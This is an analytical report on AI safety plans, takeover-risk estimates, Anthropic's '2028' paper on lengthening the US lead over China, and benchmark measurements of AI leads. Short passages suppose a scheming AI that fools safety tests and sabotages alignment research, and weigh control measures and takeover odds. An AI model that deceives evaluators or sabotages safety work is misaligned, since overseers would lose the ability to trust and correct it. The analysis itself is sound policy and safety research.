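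The company would not have all nine months for this work, because it has to save part of its lead for after the handoff. If it saves two months, it has seven for the pause.

With twenty-four months, the middle of the range for Plan B, researchers could align one system, use it to help build the next and check whether their methods still worked. They could also develop better ways to verify an international agreement, which might give them more time. Even two years would probably be too short for the main alternative to trusting AI, running copies of human minds on computers so that people can think at AI speed. According to the roadmap's very uncertain estimate, this would take three to five years with huge amounts of AI labour and possibly trillions of dollars. The roadmap describes it as very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C.

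### Whether more time means less risk

By the same formula, a month of pause at the roadmap's stopping point is worth 2.6 to 16 months of safety work without AI. That is a strong reason to save the lead for late in development, but only if the company gets there safely. The *Distillation* calls the roadmap's case for its stopping point "pretty fuzzy". It suggests that the case depends on an unstated assumption that, with good controls, the risk before that point is low compared with the risk after it.

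The extra labour may also go to the wrong problems. AI systems tend to be worse at work that is hard to measure, which includes much of safety research. The roadmap warns that AI systems are good at producing philosophy that seems valid but isn't. A late pause could then yield years' worth of experiments but very little progress on working out whether to trust the systems with the handoff.

The published risk estimates don't show how much the extra time itself helps. In Lifland's estimates, going from Plan D to Plan C adds about a month and raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 15 percentage points, while going from C to C+ adds about five months and raises it by only 5 points. The first month might be the most valuable, but it seems unlikely to be three times as valuable as the next five together. A more likely explanation is that a company willing to pause at all is also more careful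 in other ways.

Greenblatt's original figures also support this. He put the risk at about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E, though both involve almost no time for safety. The 30-point difference comes from Plan D's small team that tries to make the AI safe. His estimate for Plan A, which has ten years and an international agreement, was another 38 points lower than for Plan D.

Longer plans also come with far more resources. Lifland's estimates give Plan A about six times as long as Plan D for the dangerous period, but a million researcher-years of safety work compared with 200, and 200,000 times as much computing power for safety, according to Hamamoto. We can't tell from these figures how a careless company would do with an extra year, or a careful one with only a month.

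The estimates are matters of judgement, and they vary widely. For Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of takeover at roughly 70%, Lifland and their co-author Romeo Dean at about half, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%. That range is slightly larger than the gap between Plans D and A in Lifland's comparison. Greenblatt and Larsen wrote the roadmap together and assume the same lead and tasks, so they presumably disagree about how hard alignment is. The roadmap calls takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" of Plan C, which fits Larsen's estimate much better than Greenblatt's.

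Greenblatt's 2026 figures imply that Plan A is barely safer than Plan C, with a risk of 19% against 20%, but the two numbers may not be comparable. Lifland's risk for Plan C is 60% in the comparison of plans but about 50% in the scenario itself, so the estimates seem to be for different versions of the plan. If Greenblatt's two figures refer to similar conditions, they imply that a responsible company with a few months gets most of the benefit of a decade.

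*The current bottleneck is political will* gives weight to Greenblatt's opinion because of his excellent record in forecasting AI capabilities. That record is a good reason to listen to him on when AI will be able to do safety research. It is weaker evidence that he is right about takeover, because nobody can yet check a takeover forecast against events.

### When every step has to work

Plan C needs a responsible leader, a lead of the expected length, restrictions that hold until the pause, tests that an AI can't fool, and rivals who stay behind until the handoff is complete. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* argues that plans of this kind are fragile. Its example is Google's April 2025 safety plan, which it calls the best from any leading AI company. The paper lists eight conditions that must all be true for this plan to work, and says there are many more. The eight include that somebody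 can tell which level of capability is dangerous, and that Google will devote enough of its computing power to alignment.

If eight independent conditions each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 43%. At 80% each, it falls to 17%. Multiplying like this probably underestimates Plan C's chance of success, because its conditions are linked. A company willing to pause for months is also more likely to have built good tests and secured its models. But the links can also make things worse, because an AI that is scheming might both fool the tests and sabotage the safety research it is supposed to be doing.

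The essay proposes having several ways to succeed, so that no single failure defeats the plan. One part of Google's plan can work if the AI that helps with alignment is itself aligned, if misalignment is easy to spot, or if people can supervise the AI well enough that it doesn't need to be aligned. Similarly, in the roadmap, if the company fails to prevent scheming, its restrictions may still contain the AI, and if the restrictions fail, the AI may not be scheming.

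The company could also stop developing stronger AI, let its rivals overtake it and put all its resources into safety methods for them to use. This needs no lead, but Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that any chief executive would agree to it, and the rivals might not use the methods. Most of the other alternatives take time. If a company with a three-month lead spends two months finding out that its first approach has failed, it has only one month left for the second. With a year, it could try several.

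## Anthropic's 2028 paper and its plan to create a 12-to-24-month lead

Plan B needs a lead of at least a year, but estimates of the American lead over China run from three to nine months. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a way to make up the difference in *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026. The paper put the best American models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, and argued that the right policies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that the paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip exports.

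Anthropic describes two versions of 2028, when it expects AI to be transforming the economy and the military balance. In the first, American policymakers have made it much harder for Chinese developers to get chips and to copy American models. The United States is 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China can't match the big advances of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, policymakers have left the controls as they are or loosened them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. They are also cheap, and China quickly adopts them in its economy and armed forces.

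Anthropic thinks the lead is now roughly a few months, so its bad scenario is close to a continuation of the present, although the post introducing the paper warns of Chinese companies "even overtaking America".

### How chips would turn into months

Anthropic's argument starts with computing power. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese developers get around this by smuggling chips and renting them in other countries. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the law covers selling a chip but not using it remotely. Anthropic wants the government to close both routes, and to tighten the controls on chipmaking machines and their maintenance so that Chinese factories can't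 make replacements.

The next step is to stop Chinese developers from distilling American models. In February Anthropic accused three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Decoder. Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to also limit distillation, because it takes a lot of computing power.

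If both routes were closed, the American advantage in chips would grow and then compound. Developers with more chips can run more experiments, so they find better algorithms, which get more out of every chip. Anthropic expects this effect to strengthen as AI systems do more of the research.

The lead Aschenbrenner described depended on keeping algorithms secret, whereas Anthropic's paper treats better algorithms mainly as a result of having more computing power. The paper's recommendations cover chip smuggling, remote access to chips, chipmaking equipment, distillation and exports of American AI to other countries. They do not cover the theft of model weights, which eliminates the American lead in the AI 2027 scenario.

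The argument also depends on Anthropic's view that Chinese developers, though they have world-class talent, have kept up only because of the loopholes and distillation. If more of their progress comes from their own research, closing the loopholes will gain fewer months. Anthropic does not estimate how many months each measure would add to the lead.

### Where the compute figures come from

As evidence that the gap in computing power is widening, Anthropic reports that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures match those in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which Chris McGuire published for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. McGuire multiplied the number of chips he expected each company to make by the performance listed in its public plans.

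The 4% and 2% are his high estimates for Huawei. They assume that it makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, twice as many as in his median case. In the median case, Huawei's output is under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027, so Anthropic quoted the numbers least favourable to its argument. Epoch AI separately estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, and says the main constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips.

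However, these percentages compare two companies' output in a single year, and China's developers also use chips that they import, smuggle, rent or already own. McGuire calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, an older but still powerful design, would amount to about 9% of Nvidia's output in 2026. Importing that many legally would, together with Huawei's 4%, more than triple the computing power China gains that year.

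Anthropic's other main figure is that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. Anthropic attributes this to "one study", which it does not name. Some estimates made under the existing rules are almost as high. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the ratio at about ten, and other estimates run from five to nine.

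The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calculated a much larger ratio for chips produced in 2026 alone. In its *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the American advantage is 21 to 49 times if the United States exports no AI chips to China and nobody smuggles any. With unlimited H200 sales, it falls to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Export policy therefore greatly affects the ratio for new chips, but changes the ratio for all chips more slowly because the total includes chips from earlier years.

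Anthropic does not explain how a ratio of 11 would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. According to McGuire, the computing power used to train a frontier model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Suppose China has R times less than the United States and both keep growing at that rate. China can then match the size of an American training run after

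12 × ln R / ln 4.2 months.

| American advantage in computing power | Months until China can match a training run |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 13 |
| 9 times | 18 |
| 11 times | 20 |
| 21 times | 25 |

The result for a ratio of 11 falls within Anthropic's range. But the formula gives more than a year even for a ratio of five, and the actual lead seems to be shorter than that. Chinese developers must therefore be making up for part of their disadvantage in other ways. Raising the ratio from nine to 11 adds only about two months, so by this arithmetic, tighter chip controls alone could not turn a lead of several months into one of 12 to 24 months. Most of the increase would have to come from stopping distillation or from the compounding that Anthropic expects.

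It is also unclear how much of the present gap is due to the controls. The AI Futures Project estimates that the controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, but also that these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. By those estimates, low spending is the larger cause. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they can't buy enough chips to fill their data centres. If he is right, the controls cause much more of the gap than the 60% price increase alone would, and the United States would lose more of its lead by lifting them.

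### What the lead is for, and who would spend it

Most of Anthropic's case for a lead is about power. The company fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use frontier AI to automate repression, strengthen its armed forces and break into foreign computer systems. It wants democracies to have "breathing room" to set rules for the technology.

The paper also argues for a lead on safety grounds. Anthropic expects that if Chinese models are close behind, companies in both countries will release models sooner and test them less, and governments will avoid safety rules for fear of losing ground. A large lead would ease this pressure. Anthropic also thinks talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

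Anthropic argues that Chinese developers are less careful. It reports that only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results by 2025, and that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to care about who leads, but they aren't evidence that a leader becomes more cautious as its lead grows.

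The paper doesn't commit anyone to spending the lead on safety. Anthropic doesn't promise to pause, move computing power to alignment or hold back a model once the lead reaches a certain length, and it doesn't ask the government to require this of other companies. Nor does it set aside a number of months for safety. In the paper's good scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, which suggests that American companies are not using it up. Five months earlier, Anthropic's head of national security had told a Senate subcommittee that the goal was "as large of a lead as possible" (Chhabra 2025, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed slower development in a separate essay in September 2026.

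Aschenbrenner suggested using six months of a two-year lead for a delay. The 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's paper could also allow time for a rule that slows development, but the paper doesn't propose one.

A longer lead over China would also do little to reduce competition between American companies. In Anthropic's good scenario, a small number of American laboratories share the frontier. Each might be only weeks ahead of the next, so none could use the national lead by stopping alone. Anthropic's policies could create a long enough lead for the shorter versions of Greenblatt's Plan B, but they could not create a government willing to use it for safety. Without such a government, the result could be his Plan D with a longer lead.

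### Ding's charge of dogmatism

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in his newsletter, ChinAI. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he accuses Anthropic of holding unquestioned beliefs, claiming special insight and refusing to consider contrary evidence, and he disputes seven of its assumptions.

The first is about timing. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic now expects transformative AI by 2028. Ding suspects that the date will keep moving. He also thinks that AI may take ten years or more to affect national power, because he studied more than ten earlier technologies and found that they all spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces. If AI is similar, a two-year lead in 2028 will decide much less than Anthropic thinks, and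 any harm from the controls will have more time to build up.

Ding's history is a good reason to doubt Anthropic's prediction that armies will put each new AI capability into use within weeks. It is less relevant to misalignment, because a dangerous system could do harm inside the company that built it before anyone else had adopted it. Ding recognises that AI which improves itself could spread faster than past technologies. He responds with an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers had AI write all the code for a product, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up its work. The experiment shows that people have to reorganise their work around AI, but a team of three is weak evidence about how long a whole industry would take.

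He also objects that Anthropic describes only two possible futures, one led by democracies and one by authoritarians. In practice, companies mix American and Chinese technology. For example, the American company Perplexity lets subscribers use a Chinese model.

The accusation that Anthropic ignores contrary evidence is only partly fair, since it responds to some objections in the paper. But it takes Chinese executives' complaints about a chip shortage as evidence that the controls work, and it suspects Chinese officials who call the controls futile of trying to influence American policy. Both readings may be correct, but together they mean that almost nothing a Chinese source could say would count against the controls.

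### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Ding warns that the controls may push China to develop its own advanced chips and build supply chains that the United States can't restrict later. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes Chinese developers adapting to the restrictions with models that need less computing power. Its main example, DeepSeek, trained its V3 and R1 models on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls, so the models show skill at using limited hardware but don't show independence from American suppliers.

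Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls and still can't make enough advanced chips. It also argues that efficient methods don't replace computing power, since developers need chips to discover them and a company with more chips can use them on a larger scale. IFP also expects China to pursue self-sufficiency whether or not the United States sells it chips, so American sales would add to China's supply without slowing its own chip production.

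For the next two years, the evidence supports Anthropic's position. According to McGuire, even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. But his forecast ends in 2027, and Ding is worried about the decade after that. Export controls could lengthen the lead in 2028 but shorten it in 2035, which would be worthwhile if the most dangerous period comes soon, but not if it comes in the 2030s. Similarly, Brookings quotes Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman as saying that decisions about chip exports depend largely on how near one thinks superintelligence is.

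### Whether a larger lead helps or hinders cooperation

Ding welcomes Anthropic's interest in talking to China about safety, but argues that stricter chip controls will undermine such talks. The controls could be particularly harmful if countries come to rely on the chips themselves to verify an agreement. He allows that the controls might still be worth it, and mainly wants Anthropic to acknowledge this downside.

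He also doubts that a large American lead is necessarily safer. He cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues of a race in which each team keeps its progress private. In that model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous at low levels of capability and less dangerous at higher ones. This is a reason to distrust simple rules about races, but the result concerns the number of teams, not the size of the gaps between them.

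Chinese state media have reacted angrily. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) calls the paper ill-timed and complains that Anthropic recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in late August a social media account linked to the state broadcaster accused Anthropic of bad behaviour. The account said that before any talks, the United States would have to prove that its own AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. Officials still expected to hold talks on AI before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September.

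The controls might also make China race harder. The Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and Anthropic considers it highly motivated already. But it could still do more, such as pooling the chips now divided among Chinese companies, as it does in the scenario AI 2027, and an American plan to pull two years ahead would give it a reason to do so.

Anthropic may be right that a larger lead gives the United States more to bargain with, but the leader also has to want an agreement. In the race ending of AI 2027, the Americans refuse one because they are winning. A lead of 12 to 24 months would make refusing more tempting, and Anthropic does not explain what would prevent it.

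### Chip and distillation policy since May 2026

Washington had been loosening some of its export controls before the paper came out. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow H200 sales to China, six days after Anthropic had urged it not to in testimony. A rule in January 2026 let officials approve such sales case by case. According to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make that year.

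Few of those chips seem to have arrived. The United States approved sales to ten large Chinese companies in May 2026, but Forkast reported that the deals stalled because Chinese regulators had not cleared them. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence by December.

Congress, meanwhile, has moved towards Anthropic's position. In July it took steps to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and China denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed gave it. Faisal describes the three bills:

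- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and require companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China.

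None of this was law by 5 December. The Blackwell ban would change little at first, because the administration already refuses to let those chips go to China. If the bill passed in December, the ban could expire in the middle of 2028, the year for which Anthropic wants a long lead.

The provisions on smuggling and remote access could matter more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. The House voted 369 to 22 in January for a separate bill to close the remote-access loophole, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic wrote its paper, according to gu-log (2026), a personal blog that cites one of the paper's footnotes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sets out a case for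 leaving cloud access open: it lets the American government see what Chinese companies are doing, keeps customers for American firms and preserves leverage for later. That leverage could be valuable to a government planning to spend a lead, because the government could cut off access just as its own companies slowed down.

Progress against distillation is harder to judge. Before the paper appeared, the White House science office had issued a memo on it and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill. By the summer the Commerce Department had extended export controls to some advanced AI models, according to legal commentary cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Restrictions on who may use a model could make distillation harder, but the developers Anthropic accused were already using fraudulent accounts. The three bills in the defence package, as Faisal describes them, don't address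 distillation, although Anthropic's plan probably needs progress against it as much as tighter chip controls.

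## How large leads have been, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic hopes the United States will have a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. Most measurements since 2023 put the lead at four to eight months. It was last known to exceed a year in spring 2024. The best American company has typically been about seven weeks ahead of the next one.

Researchers estimate both leads by testing public models. Their results depend heavily on which tests they use and how they convert score differences into months.

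### How Epoch AI measures the American lead

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark, or standard test, has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which measures how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The model's expected score on the test is

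1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test should score 50% on it. Epoch AI chooses the capability and difficulty values that best reproduce all the known results. This method accounts for how hard each test is and works even if a model hasn't taken every test.

Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day by taking the best Chinese model available and finding the last time the best American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

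OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it scored about 126. In November 2023 the Chinese company 01.AI released Yi-34B, which scored about 117, roughly the level of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-3.5. American models had therefore been ahead since GPT-4's release, a gap of nearly eight months. The gap grew until a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, when it reached 14 months, the largest Epoch has recorded.

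From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and never fell below four. Every model at the frontier during that time was American.

Small changes in the scores can change the measured lead by months. In an earlier version of Epoch's data, the best Chinese model on 1 December 2025 scored about 145, and OpenAI's o3, released that April, scored nearly 147. This put Chinese models seven and a half months behind. In a later version, DeepSeek's V3.2, released on 1 December, scores 146.5 and o3 scores 147.3, which counts as a tie. The next clear American advance was GPT-5 in August, so the same rule now gives a gap of about four months on 1 December.

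### Open-weight models in 2026

Epoch also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this comparison is a rough guide to the American lead over China.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months and 8 ECI points behind between January and late May 2026. Its October 2025 study had found an average lag of three months since January 2023. That lag is much shorter than the seven months for Chinese models over almost the same period, probably in part because American companies such as Meta made some of the best open-weight models in those years.

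The four-month average lag also depends on a lenient test. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months.

Converting the 8 points directly into months gives a third estimate. The best public score rose from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 159 in April 2026 (GPT-5.5 Pro), or about 1.1 points a month. At that rate, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months.

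Progress has since sped up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. The best score rose by about 2.2 points a month from April to November, so a gap of 8 points would now equal a lead of less than four months. Epoch changed its scoring method during that period, but this moved stronger models' scores by only about one point on average.

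Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models.

### DeepSeek V4 and the choice of tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek estimated the lag at three to six months.

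CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas and gave each area equal weight. It committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Two of the nine, ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and PortBench, are not public.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
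| FrontierScience (expert-level science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

On mathematics, DeepSeek V4 is about as good as the American models, but on the last three benchmarks it is far behind. DeepSeek may have trained its model to do well on the well-known public tests. The mathematics tests are also too easy to separate strong models, since all three models score above 90%. A developer that mostly reports results on such tests will seem close to the frontier even if it hasn't trained for them.

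CAISI combines the results using a simpler version of Epoch's method, which gives each question a difficulty but no slope. DeepSeek V4 scores 800 on the resulting scale and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. DeepSeek V4's closest match among the leading American models is GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

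Epoch's scores for the same month imply a shorter lag of five months. Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot on 20 April, scored 151.6, and an American model, Gemini 3 Pro, had passed that level in November 2025. CAISI considered a different model, DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI's estimate of eight months is probably more accurate for difficult, unfamiliar work, because it gives more weight to tests that developers could not prepare for. Epoch has data on many more models and can track the gap over several years.

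### Kimi K3

Three months later, many people thought the lead had disappeared. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages. Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 tested either vision or the ability to carry out a task over many steps as an agent. None tested hacking, biology or work with very long documents.

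scaling01 then measured Kimi K3's lag on two indexes. One was the ECI, using a preliminary score of 155.5 calculated from the first available results. The other came from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of the weight to agent tasks and short programming problems.

| | Artificial Analysis | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Time since American models were at Kimi K3's level | 1.2–1.6 months | 4.4–5.3 months |
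| Lag between the American and Chinese trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| If the trends continue | China overtakes in late 2027 | China does not overtake |

The same model can be one month behind or five, depending on the index. Artificial Analysis is better for judging how useful a model is for everyday office and programming work. The ECI includes more of the hard problems on which Kimi K3 did poorly. For example, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The plans in the previous sections depend on AI that can take over research, so the ECI is more relevant to them, though neither index measures that ability directly.

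UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint government assessment, found a clear gap in hacking ability between Kimi K3 and the best American models. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of attack 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. The assessment does not convert these results into a lead in months.

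The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as American models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched an American model released nearly seven months before it. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. But AISI warned that open-weight models had yet to match two large American advances from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

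By October, GLM-5.3 had scored 160 on Epoch's hacking index, close to GPT-5.5's 162 and Mythos Preview's 165, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They put the lag at six to seven months. This suggests that the narrowing AISI measured had not continued, but Epoch and AISI use different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap grew again after July.

### Looking backward and forward

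All these estimates measure how long ago American models were as capable as Chinese models are now. But a company deciding whether to pause needs to know how long its rivals will take to reach its current level. The two periods would be the same if everyone progressed at the same steady speed.

scaling01 estimated the second for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available to a limited group in April 2026. If Moonshot and Z.ai, the developer of GLM, continue on their own trends, they will match it in late December 2026, nearly nine months after its release. On the trend for Chinese models as a whole, it will take 11 months. The 90% ranges are wide, and for the national trend they run from about nine to 14 months.

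The forward-looking lag is roughly twice the backward-looking one because Mythos Preview was a big step ahead of earlier models and American scores on the ECI were rising faster. By the forward-looking measure, the lead in the middle of 2026 was longer than most published estimates. It might have been close to the one-year minimum for Plan B, in which the US government spends the lead. But the estimate assumes that past trends continue, and a new Chinese model could suddenly shorten it.

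### Percentages and personal estimates

Some widely quoted figures give the American lead over China as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", since the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, the gap was about 3%.

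Percentage gaps in ECI scores are hard to compare with leads in months. Kimi K3's preliminary score was 155.5 and Fable 5's was 160, a gap of 2.8%, but Kimi K3 was about five months behind. By the same calculation, GPT-4 (March 2023) is only 28% behind Fable 5.2 (November 2026). The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every score would make the percentage gaps much smaller without any change in the models.

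Bloomberg Intelligence's figures are more useful as a series, and they suggest that Chinese models gained ground during 2026 on the tests the company follows. But the gap could have narrowed partly because American models were approaching the maximum score.

Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind. His first figure doesn't fit Epoch's record, in which the gap never exceeded 14 months. In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, put the American lead at six months. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a warning that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and action against distillation. This is the most recent estimate, but it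 is a forecast and doesn't show that the gap has already grown.

The main estimates are:

| Date | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, ECI | 7 months on average (4–14) |
| January 2023–October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | 3 months on average |
| March 2026 | Stanford AI Index | Best Chinese and American models | 2.7% |
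| January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter test; 8 points |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4, its own estimate | 3–6 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4, nine benchmarks | 8 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 months |
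| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4–5.3 months |
| October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Best Chinese and American models | About 3% |
| October 2026 | Zhang Yaqin | Personal estimate | 2–3 months |
| October 2026 | Jake Sullivan | Personal estimate | 6 months |

The lowest estimates come from everyday tasks and from a Chinese academic's general impression, and the highest recent one comes from a set of benchmarks that includes private tests. The higher figures deserve more weight in judging how long China would need to build AI that can do research. Even so, eight months is well short of the lead Anthropic wants.

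The table doesn't establish whether the lead has grown or shrunk since 2023. Chinese models have clearly narrowed the gap from 14 months in May 2024. After that, the differences between methods are as large as any change over time.

### Models that outsiders can't test

Comparisons of public models can miss months of progress. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though this may not have been the version the company announced on 7 April. The public could not use an Anthropic model of similar ability until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. scaling01 estimates the two models' ECI scores at 161 and 160. Anyone comparing only public models would therefore have seen this level of ability three and a half months after Anthropic's staff did.

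Chinese developers also wait between finishing a model and releasing it, so only the difference in waiting times affects the true lead. scaling01 thinks that American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly, which could add about a month to the true lead. The true lead could be longer still when an American company holds a model back for other reasons. Outsiders know too little about unreleased Chinese models to make the same calculation for them.

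### How far the best American company is ahead of the next

A company that stops alone can spend only its lead over its closest rival. We can measure that lead too, using Epoch's scores and release dates. The table below lists the models that set a new public record between April 2025 and April 2026, and how long it took another company to match or pass each score. If a company released several record-setting models on the same day, the table includes only the best one. The scores are from Epoch AI, except for Fable 5's, which is from scaling01.

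| Record | Company | Released | ECI score | First match by another company | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 12 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 147.4 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8 |
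| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 14 |
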